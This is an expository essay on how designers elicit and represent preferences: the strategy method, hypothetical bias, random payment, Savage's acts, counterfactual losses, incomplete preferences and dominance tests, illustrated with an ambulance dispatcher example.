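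But people may not do what they say they would. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine gave mixed results. Some of the experiments let people change their answers once the situation had arisen, and few did (2 of 63 in an insurance experiment and 15% in an experiment on trust). These results are encouraging, but a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, and Brandts and Charness acknowledge that counting studies is a crude method.

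The main exception is punishment, which is a problem for anyone designing a threat. In one experiment, 42% of people punished a selfish move when they saw it happen, but nobody committed to doing so in advance. In another, 56% of people who responded live punished an unfavourable move that followed a deceptive message, compared with 28% under the strategy method. All five studies that measured punishment or the rejection of unfair offers found less of it under the strategy method. If the direction of each difference were random, the chance of all five showing less would be 1 in 32.

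Differences also seem more likely when people have few situations to consider. Four of the 13 comparisons with at most two options showed a clear difference, but none of the 16 with more options did. Brandts and Charness are cautious about this pattern because the studies differed in many other ways.

They found no case in which an effect appeared under the strategy method but not in live play. In the deception experiment, for instance, people punished deceivers about twice as often as honest players under both methods, though overall punishment rates differed. The strategy method may therefore be better for learning what influences a person's behaviour than for predicting how often they will act in a certain way.

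When the methods disagree, the designer has to decide which answer to use, because the experiments don't show which one expresses the person's preference. The dispatcher may say in advance that the garage deserves another chance, but then cancel the contract in anger when an ambulance comes back late. Selten wanted to elicit thoughtful behaviour, and a designer who sees anger as a distortion will prefer the advance answer. However, the dispatcher may not appreciate how much a late return matters until one happens, which is a reason to prefer the choice made at the time.

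There is also a theoretical reason to expect the two methods to give different results. Chen and Schonger argue in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that people care about more than payments, and that what someone decides for one situation may affect how they feel in another. The standard theory treats the methods as equivalent because it considers only the payments, which are the same under both. For example, a dispatcher who promises to lend crews generously in a disaster that will almost certainly never happen might then feel more comfortable refusing ordinary requests. Under direct response, the dispatcher would not have made that promise. Chen and Schonger report that the resulting bias can be substantial.

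### Options that nobody has offered

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms let the designer infer some of the dispatcher's preferences from others, but not how much the dispatcher would pay for a second ambulance. If nobody has offered the dispatcher one, the designer has to ask the dispatcher.

The cheapest way to learn preferences about behaviour that never occurs is to ask hypothetical questions, in which nobody pays or receives anything. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that each used the same method to obtain hypothetical and real payments. Across their 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 1.35, though some ratios were much higher. The bias tended to be smaller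 when people chose between options than when they named an amount.

If everyone overstated every value by 35%, rankings would not change and the designer could divide by 1.35 to correct the values. But the bias varies between studies, so a correction based on the median could be far too small or too large in a particular case. The bias matters most when the designer compares a hypothetical value with a real cost. If the dispatcher says a second ambulance is worth $135,000 a year but would pay only $100,000, a designer who trusts the answer will wrongly buy one for $120,000.

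A designer who can implement the options can give the answers real consequences without carrying out every choice. Suppose the designer asks the dispatcher to choose between the two standby rules in each of ten pairs, then draws one pair at random and uses the dispatcher's pick for the next shift. The dispatcher has no reason to lie, because a false answer about a pair has no effect unless the designer draws that pair, and then it can only give the dispatcher a worse rule.

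This argument assumes that the dispatcher's preferences satisfy monotonicity, meaning that a gamble becomes better when one of its possible prizes is replaced with a better one and the others stay the same. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) prove that paying for one randomly drawn answer elicits truthful answers under this condition, and that it is essentially the only payment method that does so if we assume nothing beyond monotonicity.

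Carrying out every choice can lead people with ordinary preferences to give misleading answers. Suppose the designer twice offers the dispatcher an extra crew in either the north or the south. The dispatcher would choose the north if there were only one offer, but would rather have one extra crew in each district than two in the north. If both choices are carried out, the dispatcher will choose the south once. Azrieli and colleagues show that carrying out every choice works when a person's favourite options don't interact in this way, so that the best combination consists of the best option from each menu.

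Some people who violate the independence axiom also violate monotonicity when they treat the whole experiment as a single gamble, even though monotonicity sounds hard to reject. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) describes a pair of experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

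Suppose the designer asks the first of these questions along with three others that pay nothing, and draws one of the four at random. Someone who multiplies the probabilities will see a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. They may pick the $4,000 gamble, although they would have taken the certain $3,000 if the first question had been the only one. Someone who considers each question as if the designer had already drawn it will answer truthfully. Whether random payment works therefore depends on how the person thinks about the draw.

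Random payment also gives people no incentive to answer carefully about situations they consider impossible. If the dispatcher is sure there will be no flood, they expect a careless answer about floods to have no effect on their payment. The strategy method has the same problem because it is a version of random payment in which the course of the game determines which answer counts.

### When the question creates the preference

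So far we have assumed that the person already has a preference and the designer only has to get an honest report of it. But psychologists have found that people sometimes form a preference when they hear the question, and that the wording can determine which one they form. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews this evidence.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the best-known example in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of gambles with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier one a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose between the gambles in each pair and later priced each gamble separately. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the riskier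 gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price and adjust too little for the chance of losing.

Real payments do not always solve the problem. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy products such as wine and computer accessories for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. Students with above-median numbers stated values 57% to 107% higher than the others, depending on the product. Yet almost all the students valued a cordless keyboard above a trackball, and a better wine above a worse one. The irrelevant number changed how much they would pay but had little effect on their ranking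 of similar products.

The ambulance designer can therefore trust the order of u(b) and u(c) more than their exact values. To find the values, the designer could ask the dispatcher for a break-even probability and, separately, to choose between gambles. If the answers disagree, averaging them would give a precise number that neither answer supports. The designer would be safer keeping both values as possibilities and asking again in the form closest to the design decision.

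### Options that could not exist

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences. The theory starts with a set of states, which are the ways the world might be, and a set of consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and the person has to rank all the acts.

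Suppose tonight has four possible states: a call from both districts, only the north, only the south, or neither. (Savage's theory requires infinitely many states, but four are enough to show the problem.) With the four endings as consequences, there are 4⁴ = 256 acts. One of them gives ending a in every state, so the ambulance reaches a patient in each district even if nobody calls. An act that gives the same consequence in every state is a constant act, and Savage's theory requires one for every consequence.

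Constant acts give the same consequence in every state, so we can use a person's preferences between them to rank consequences without knowing how likely the person thinks each state is. We can then use bets to find those probabilities. If the person would rather win a prize when it rains than when it snows, we conclude that they think rain is more likely. This inference is valid only if the prize is worth as much to them in the rain as in the snow.

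Robert Aumann challenged that assumption in a letter to Savage (Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published by Jacques Drèze). In his example, a man loves his wife, who needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a fair coin landing heads. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him without her. Under Savage's method, this preference would wrongly imply that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads.

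The error can be large. Suppose winning $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and .25 if she dies. If p is the probability of her survival, the bet on her is worth p, and the bet on the coin is worth half of p + .25(1 − p). These are equal at p = .2, so he would bet on her survival even if he thought she had only a 21% chance. If he thinks she has a 50% chance, he will bet exactly like someone who thinks she has an 80% chance and values the money equally either way. In general, if we change the probability of a state and adjust the utilities in that state to compensate, the person's preferences over acts stay the same.

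Savage replied later that month. He agreed that the difficulties were serious, but was prepared to live with them until something better came along. He suggested that a consequence should describe everything that matters to the person, so "$100 and my wife alive" is a different consequence from "$100 and my wife dead". The value of a consequence then doesn't depend on the state. But there must be an act that gives the man $100 and a living wife in every state, including those in which the operation kills her. Savage accepted this, and was willing to imagine that she dies in the medical sense and yet returns to her husband in good health.

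The two letters show why the problem is hard to avoid. If we describe consequences briefly, their value may depend on the state, but if we describe them fully, many combinations of states and consequences become impossible. The encyclopedia article *Savage, Leonard James* points out that some consequences cannot occur in a constant act. Risk is one of them, since an act with the same outcome in every state carries no risk. So a dispatcher who dislikes having gambled with patients' lives, even when everyone survives, can't include that dislike in the description of a consequence.

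John Broome raised a related worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and gave a simple example in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning it down would be cowardly, so his preferences form a cycle.

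We can remove the cycle by distinguishing between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains. Maurice then ranks home instead of Rome first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains. Transitivity now requires him to prefer the first of these outcomes to the last. No choice could reveal this preference, because Maurice can't choose which trip he turns down by staying at home. A designer who describes outcomes in enough detail to make someone's choices consistent may have to attribute to that person preferences that no observation could confirm.

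One response is to avoid constant acts by letting the utility of a consequence depend on its context, as Gaifman and Liu (2015) propose in *Context-Dependent Utilities*. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020), in *States and Contingencies*, recommend replacing states with "contingencies" when we want preferences to be observable. Unlike a state, a contingency need not resolve all uncertainty. For example, "there is a call from the south" leaves open how the ambulance will get there. The designer can offer bets on contingencies, but loses some of the power of the full theory. Gilboa and colleagues note that states and contingencies coincide in simple problems.

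Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, traces part of the problem to how a state is defined. If a state specifies the consequence of every available action, some of the acts in Savage's theory will contradict it. For example, if a state specifies that waiting north leads to b, then an act that consists of waiting north but leads to a in that state is incoherent, and no experiment could offer it. This limits what choices can reveal about a person's beliefs.

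The ambulance designer avoids some of these difficulties by telling the dispatcher the probabilities instead of inferring them. But the question that defines u(b) still involves b occurring for certain, and none of the three standby rules can make that happen. The dispatcher has to imagine it, and the answer may depend on what they imagine. Someone who pictures an ambulance deliberately ignoring the south may value b less than someone who pictures a blocked road.

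### Caring about what would have happened

So far, events that never occur have mattered only because they help us choose between policies. Some people also care about them directly. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a treatment than to let one die by withholding it, even though the patient dies in both cases. To express this preference, we need to know what would have happened under the other decision.

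*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) develops a theory of such attitudes. Let Y(d) be the outcome a person would have under decision d, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Statisticians call the values Y(d) the person's potential outcomes, and we observe only the one for the decision taken. A loss is the negative of a utility. A standard loss depends on the decision and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss can depend on all the potential outcomes. A policy's risk is its expected loss.

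Even a perfect experiment may not reveal the risk. Suppose 60% of patients survive without a treatment and 70% survive with it. Let h be the share of patients who would survive without the treatment but die with it. The share whom the treatment would save must then be h + .1. The survival rates are consistent with any h from 0 to .3, and a larger trial will not narrow this range because nobody can both receive and not receive the treatment.

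Suppose killing a patient counts as a loss of 2 and failing to save one counts as a loss of 1. If we ignore the patients for whom the treatment makes no difference, treating everyone has a risk of 2h and treating no one has a risk of h + .1. Treatment is better if h is below .1 and worse if h is above .1, so the doctor can't decide from the trial alone. If both kinds of death count as a loss of 1, the difference in risk between treating everyone and treating no one is h − (h + .1) = −.1, so treatment is better whatever h is.

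Koch and Imai prove a general version of this result. A loss is additive if we can write it as

loss(d; Y) = c(Y) + Σ w_k(d, Y(k)), summing over all the decisions k

Each weight w_k depends on the decision taken and on one potential outcome. The term c can depend on all the potential outcomes together, but not on the decision. All the terms may also depend on the person's recorded characteristics. The theorem is that we can identify the difference in risk between every pair of policies from data if and only if the loss is additive.

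The theorem assumes strong ignorability. This means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision each person received is unrelated to their potential outcomes, and every decision had some chance of being taken. A randomised trial satisfies this, but an ambulance log may not if dispatchers send the best crews to the patients who sound most ill and the log doesn't record how they sounded.

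Additivity is sufficient because each weight involves only one potential outcome, so we can find its average from similar people who received that decision. The term c cancels when we compare two policies. Additivity is necessary because any other loss depends on the joint distribution of the same person's potential outcomes, as the doctor's loss depends on h, and we can't learn that distribution from any data.

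Additive losses can still express some kinds of regret. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release someone before trial, release them under supervision, or detain them. The judge wants to prevent crime but regrets using a harsh measure when a milder one would have been enough. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 100 to a new crime, 5 to supervision and 12 to detention, and adds a regret of 10 for each milder option that would have prevented a crime just as well.

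| Decision | Chance of no new crime | Risk without regret | Risk with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | .80 | 20 | 20 |
| Supervise | .90 | 15 | 23 |
| Detain | 1 | 12 | 29 |

Regret reverses the order of the three options. The regret for supervision, for example, is 10 × .80 = 8, because 80% of people would have committed no crime if released. The judge can estimate this percentage from similar people whom the courts did release, so the risk is identifiable. The risk is no longer identifiable if the judge adds a penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime but would not have done so under supervision, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes of the same person and so the loss is no longer additive.

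With two possible decisions, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some standard loss. With three or more, an additive loss can produce rankings that no standard loss can. The regret for detaining someone depends on how they would have behaved if released or supervised, while a standard loss for detention depends only on what happens under detention.

A loss that isn't additive may become usable if the designer knows more about the potential outcomes. For example, if the treatment never kills anyone, then h = 0 and the survival rates determine the expected loss. Koch and Imai show that when there are only two possible outcomes, an assumption of this kind makes every counterfactual loss additive. Their test for additivity needs no data, so a designer can check before running a trial whether the trial could answer the question.

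Critics doubt that counterfactual preferences are coherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give a Russian roulette example in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose a person gets a utility of 1 for choosing the first gun if it spares them and the second would have killed them, but only 0.5 for choosing the second gun if it spares them and the first would have killed them. If the two outcomes are independent, the first gun has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the second has 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. The person therefore chooses the gun that is more likely to kill them.

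Koch and colleagues reply that the preference is absurd for guns but not for every decision with the same numbers. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would avoid it if they had to pay cash bail. A judge might still prefer release, because burdening someone who would have stayed out of trouble seems worse than failing to prevent a crime. They also prove that counterfactual preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if we define them over the decision and all potential outcomes together. If we consider only what actually happens, these preferences can violate the axioms, just as Maurice's choices form a cycle until we include what he turned down.

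This defence requires the decision-maker to rank a very wide range of options, including "oracle" policies, which treat each patient according to what would happen under every treatment. A doctor following such a policy would give the drug to exactly the patients it would save. No doctor can do this, so the decision-maker has to rank policies that they could never choose, as with Savage's constant acts.

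## Comparing policies when some outcomes are not ranked

Suppose the designer finally asks the dispatcher to choose between b, where the ambulance reaches only the northern patient, and c, where it reaches only the southern one. The dispatcher replies that neither is better. This could mean that b and c are equally good or that they are incomparable. The designer needs to know which, because a single utility function can represent the dispatcher's preference if they are equally good but not if they are incomparable. Even if they are incomparable, the designer may be able to rule out some policies.

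### The small-improvement test

If the dispatcher says that neither b nor c is better, the designer can find out whether they are equally good or incomparable by slightly improving one of them. The designer first checks that the dispatcher prefers b⁺, in which the ambulance arrives a minute sooner, to b, then asks about b⁺ and c. If b and c were equally good, b⁺ would have to be better than c. So if the dispatcher still says that neither b⁺ nor c is better, b and c must be incomparable.

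This reasoning relies on transitivity, which can fail when the improvement is very small. People may notice a minute's difference between two northern rescues but overlook it when they compare a northern rescue with a southern one. The designer can guard against this by using a larger improvement and by running a second test that improves c instead of b. The test also can't show whether the gap is permanent.

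Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They also conclude that a positive result need not make rational choice impossible, and arguably does so only if the person's preference is complete. The dispatcher's answers show why. With a complete preference, "neither is better" would mean a tie, so b would tie with c and c with b⁺. Since b⁺ is better than b, this would violate transitivity. With an incomplete preference, nothing is wrong with the answers, and the dispatcher can choose sensibly by avoiding any option that is worse than another on the menu. That rules out b and permits b⁺ and c.

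Inconsistent answers to differently worded questions may also indicate a gap. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses experiments by Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared two ways of asking about the same trade-off. In one, people chose between two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach, and in the other, they filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good. The procedures gave systematically different rankings, which suggests that many people had no clear preference before they were asked.

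### Letting people choose several options, or none

The small-improvement test relies on what people say. Economists have also looked for choices that distinguish indifference from incomparability when something is at stake.

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people mark as many options as they liked on each menu. The 138 participants saw 50 menus drawn from six options, each a pair of £10 gift cards. The menus covered every possible set of two, three or four options. Participants started with £2.40, and at the end the computer drew one of their menus at random. Their reward depended on what they had marked on it:

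| Marked earlier | Final choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the options | One they had marked | That option and £2.40 |
| Some of the options | One they had not marked | That option and £1.20 |
| Every option | None allowed | A random option and £2.40 |

Someone who is indifferent between all the options loses nothing by marking them all, while someone who likes one option less than the rest has a reason not to, because they might receive it. But people who leave at least one option unmarked can mark a second-best option along with the best one without penalty, because they can still take the best one at the end. Some apparent ties may therefore come from people who had a preference but were delaying their choice.

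Gerasimou measured consistency by the smallest number of a person's choices that he had to remove for the rest to fit a complete and transitive preference. For 100 of the 138 participants (72%), he had to remove at most 15 of the 50 choices. That threshold is generous, but each of 10,000 simulated participants who chose at random required at least 25 removals. Five people were perfectly consistent. Of the 100 participants within the threshold, 83 had at least one tie between different options, and the average number of tied pairs was more than three. A designer who assumes that every choice expresses a strict preference will therefore often be wrong.

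Everyone in this experiment had to mark something, so it could not detect incomparability. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, adds a second group that could avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay this cost, since any of the options will do. About 55% of participants fitted one of the models he tested reasonably well, with 33% best explained by complete preferences and 22% by incomplete ones. The incomplete preferences often included ties as well as incomparable options, and people chose differently in the two cases, as the theory predicts.

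Similar experiments use gambles, which are closer to the choice between standby rules. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer reported in 2006 that people sometimes postponed choosing between a gamble and a sure amount until a later session, even though postponing cost them a little. In a more recent online experiment, over 1,300 people compared monetary gambles on a random event. In the main sample, 39% expressed incompleteness at least once, but those people did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. Many people therefore seem to have gaps in their preferences, though only in a small share of comparisons. A single gap can still matter a great deal to a designer if it falls between two outcomes that distinguish the leading policies, as b and c do.

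Not every method finds gaps. In *Identifying choice correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021), people chose between four paid tasks and earned a small bonus for each additional task they selected. Complete and transitive preferences could explain 40% of the choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain any more. This method may be less suited to finding gaps than Gerasimou's second one, because the bonus gives people no way to postpone a choice.

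### Several utilities at once

If the dispatcher can't rank b against c, the designer can represent the preference by a set of utility functions, some giving b the higher utility and others c. One lottery then counts as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave the standard result of this kind in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), which keeps the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a suitable form of continuity.

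With finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. By independence, whether one lottery is at least as good as another depends only on the differences between their probabilities. If two such differences are improvements, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either. The improvements therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that it includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, each of which corresponds to a utility function. If the preference is complete and does not rank all lotteries equally, the cone is itself a half-space, so one utility function is enough.

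Suppose two utility functions represent the dispatcher's preference. Both give a (both districts) a utility of 1 and d (neither) a utility of 0. The first gives b a utility of .8 and c a utility of .4, and the second reverses these figures. The standby rules then have the following expected utilities:

| Policy | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wait north | .700 | .500 |
| Wait south | .500 | .700 |
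| Wait between | .584 | .584 |
| Toss a coin between north and south | .600 | .600 |

The dispatcher can't rank any of the three original rules against another. But tossing a coin is better than waiting between the districts under both functions, so the designer can reject "wait between". Comparing the original rules in pairs would not have revealed this. (In general, the coin toss is better whenever u(b) + u(c) is above 2/3.)

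The improvement needed to close a gap can measure how wide the gap is. In this example, b must gain more than .4 under the second utility function to be better than c under both, so a gain of .3 would leave the two incomparable. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that Karni and Vierø have developed measures of how incomplete one person's preferences are compared with another's. In their analysis of a portfolio problem, greater incompleteness enlarges the set of undominated positions.

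A set of utilities can explain gaps but not cycles, because if every function ranks L above M and M above N, then every function ranks L above N. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports that violations of completeness and transitivity appear together in its data on choice under uncertainty. Earlier theorists showed that preferences with both gaps and cycles are coherent in principle, but nobody has yet developed a model of such preferences in the independence-based form that the standard theories of risk share, or tested it on data.

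### How many utilities are needed

The preceding method requires the designer to know how the dispatcher ranks gambles, but often the designer knows only how the dispatcher ranks trajectories. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) studies what follows from such a ranking, which may leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. The paper gives each trajectory a list of numbers, chosen so that one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when each of its numbers is at least as high as the corresponding number for the other.

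Representing the dispatcher's ranking takes two numbers for each ending, for example (3, 3) for a, (2, 1) for b, (1, 2) for c and (0, 0) for d. The first number orders the endings a, b, c, d, and the second orders them a, c, b, d. Each order is a linear extension of the partial ranking, which means it keeps all the existing rankings and adds the missing ones. The two orders differ only on b and c, the two endings the dispatcher leaves unranked.

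The order dimension of a partial ranking is the smallest number of linear extensions that agree on exactly the rankings it contains. Drago and colleagues prove that this is also the smallest number of utilities that can represent it. For a larger example, suppose an ambulance service has ten districts and a trajectory can end with the ambulance having reached any subset of them, which gives 1,024 endings. The dispatcher prefers one ending to another only if it includes all the same districts and at least one more. Ten linear extensions can represent this ranking, each giving first priority to a different district and using the others to break ties. If one ending includes a district that another lacks, it ranks higher in the extension that puts that district first. Two endings that each include a district the other lacks therefore appear in both orders. The order dimension of this ranking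 is exactly ten.

Finding the smallest set is much harder for rankings without such a neat structure. Every incomparable pair has to appear in one order on some line and in the opposite order on another. Putting x above y also puts everything better than x above everything worse than y, so some reversals can't share a line. The task is to fit all the reversals into as few lines as possible, which resembles colouring a map with as few colours as possible when neighbouring countries must differ.

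Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that even deciding whether three lines are enough is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no one has found a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists think there is none. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a number of lines reasonably close to the minimum in every case.

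If the designer can accept more lines than necessary, Drago and colleagues offer a fast method:

1. Divide the trajectories into as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set in which every pair is ranked.
2. For each chain, construct a linear extension that puts the chain's members above everything incomparable to them.
3. Convert each line into a utility by giving its trajectories decreasing numbers.

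Two incomparable trajectories belong to different chains, so each ranks above the other on one of the lines. The number of lines equals the size of the largest set of trajectories in which no pair is ranked. With ten districts, there are 252 lines, the number of ways to reach exactly five districts, although ten lines would be enough.

### When one policy dominates another

The numbers on these lines are ordinal, so the designer can't evaluate a policy by averaging them. Even a complete ranking of trajectories is compatible with infinitely many utility functions, which may rank policies differently. Drago and colleagues therefore look for policies that are better under every compatible utility function.

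Suppose four trajectories have the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst. We can imagine that an ambulance arrives within five minutes, within ten, within fifteen, or not at all. Drago and colleagues compare two policies with these probabilities, and two utility functions that both fit the ranking:

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 | Trajectory 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | .4 | .3 | .1 | .2 |
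| Policy π′ | .3 | .2 | .4 | .1 |
| First utility | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second utility | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Under the first utility, π scores 2.9 and π′ scores 2.7. Under the second, π scores 7.7 and π′ scores 8.1. Policy π gives faster arrivals more often, but it also doubles how often the ambulance fails to arrive. The second utility assigns a far lower value to a failure than to a delay, so π′ scores higher under it.

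No one could check every compatible utility in turn, but cumulative sums give the answer directly. We add up each policy's probabilities from the best trajectory downwards:

| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectories 1–2 | Trajectories 1–3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π | .4 | .7 | .8 | 1 |
| π′ | .3 | .5 | .9 | 1 |
| Difference | .1 | .2 | −.1 | 0 |

Policy π does at least as well as π′ under every compatible utility if and only if none of the differences is negative. If, in addition, at least one is positive, π dominates π′. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Here some differences are positive and others are negative, so neither policy dominates.

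To see why the test works, write S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the first three differences. We can rearrange the difference in expected utility as

S₁ · [u(1) − u(2)] + S₂ · [u(2) − u(3)] + S₃ · [u(3) − u(4)]

The ranking guarantees that each gap in brackets is positive but doesn't limit its size. If no S is negative, the total can't be negative. If some S is negative, a utility with a large enough gap in that position makes the total negative. In the example, the first utility has gaps of 1, 1 and 1, so the total is .1 + .2 − .1 = .2. The second has gaps of 1, 1 and 7, so the total is .1 + .2 − .7 = −.4.

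A person can therefore rank every trajectory and still leave the designer with no ranking of the policies. Dominance becomes less likely as the number of trajectories grows, because a single difference of the wrong sign rules it out. If we draw the probabilities for two policies at random, treating all N trajectories alike, the chance that one policy dominates the other is 2/N. This is 1 in 2 for four trajectories and 1 in 500 for a thousand. Real policies are not random, and a designer may well find one that dominates the rest, but dominance alone will rarely reduce a long list to a single policy.

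The same is true of the standby rules. Suppose the dispatcher decides after all that b is better than c. The cumulative sums down to c are then .30, .80 and .80 for waiting north, and .30, .30 and .80 for waiting south, so waiting north dominates waiting south. For waiting between, they are .32, .54 and .76. Waiting between has a slightly better chance than waiting north of reaching both districts, but a worse chance of reaching at least one, so the two remain unranked. To rank them, the designer needs to know how much better one ending is than another.

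### Dominance under a partial ranking

When the ranking of trajectories is partial, Drago and colleagues prove that one policy does at least as well as another under every compatible utility exactly when it passes the cumulative-sum test for every linear extension. Ten trajectories with no rankings between them have 3.6 million linear extensions, and twenty have more than two billion billion. They have no fast algorithm for this problem and conjecture that it is hard.

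However, there seems to be a fast method that uses sets of trajectories instead of linear extensions. A set is upward closed if, whenever it contains a trajectory, it also contains everything that ranks above it. The first n trajectories on any linear extension form an upward-closed set, and every upward-closed set comes first on some linear extension. So one policy does at least as well as another exactly when it gives at least as much probability to every upward-closed set. There may be very many of these sets too, but we don't need to list them. A standard minimum-cut algorithm can find the set where the first policy's probability minus the second's is lowest, in time that grows polynomially with the number of trajectories. If the first policy gives that set at least as much probability as the second does, the same is true for every other upward-closed set.

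For the dispatcher's original ranking, which leaves b and c unranked, the sets to check are small enough to list:

| Upward-closed set | Wait north | Wait south | Wait between |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | .30 | .30 | .32 |
| a, b | .80 | .30 | .54 |
| a, c | .30 | .80 | .54 |
| a, b, c | .80 | .80 | .76 |

None of these rules dominates another. But some comparisons don't depend on the missing ranking. Suppose a faster ambulance, also waiting in the north, would reach both districts with probability .34, only the north with .50 and neither with .16. Its figures would be .34, .84, .34 and .84, so it would dominate the present "wait north" rule whatever the dispatcher thinks of b and c.

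How to test dominance without listing the trajectories remains an open question. A shift with 20 steps and ten possible events at each step has 10²⁰ trajectories, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to that number would take far too long. Drago and colleagues also suggest looking for weaker kinds of dominance, such as one that considers only some of the compatible utilities. Alternatively, the designer can fill in the missing rankings, but Burone and Decancq (2026) argue in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that any way of doing this involves a normative choice.

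### How forced choices distort the data

A designer can use these methods only if the data show which pairs are incomparable. Most methods for learning from comparisons make the person choose, or at best let them call the options equal. Suppose the dispatcher can't compare c with either b or b⁺, and picks at random when forced to choose. The dispatcher picks b⁺ over b 99% of the time. If the designer collects equally many choices for each pair and fits the Bradley–Terry model, c comes out halfway between b and b⁺, and the model gets every pair wrong:

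| Choice | Actual frequency | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| b⁺ over b | 99% | 81% |
| b⁺ over c | 50% | 68% |
| c over b | 50% | 68% |

The model attributes two preferences to the dispatcher that they don't have. It also greatly underestimates how reliably the dispatcher will choose the faster ambulance. No set of single utilities would do better, because c's utility can't equal both b's and b⁺'s.

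*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a general version of this point. A person choosing between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, so a learner that assumes complete preferences will take the person to be less than fully rational. The paper is about machines that decide when to defer to a person, and a machine that underestimates someone's rationality has less reason to defer to them.

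In a laboratory experiment with real goods, people who had to choose were generally less consistent than people who could decline to choose. The difference seemed to shrink during the experiment, perhaps because the people who had to choose gradually worked out what they wanted. So forced choices may sometimes help people form a preference, but their early answers will then be a poor guide to it.

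### Learning from "cannot compare" answers

Discarding pairs that people can't compare throws away evidence about where their objectives conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses this evidence. The person compares two trajectories and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The method assumes that the person has d objectives, such as speed and safety, and that the designer knows d.

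Let δ₁ to δ_d be the amounts by which the first trajectory is better on each objective, with negative numbers where it is worse. Each answer gets a score:

- First better: half the sum of the δs
- Second better: minus half the sum of the δs
- Equally good: α
- Cannot compare: β + γs

Here s measures how much the δs differ. It is the square root of the sum of their squared distances from their average. The constants α and β reflect how readily the person gives each of the last two answers, and γ reflects how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

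For two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = .5, the model gives these probabilities:

| Advantage in speed, safety | First better | Second better | Equally good | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3, −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that added up the two objectives would treat the last two rows identically, because the advantages sum to zero in both.

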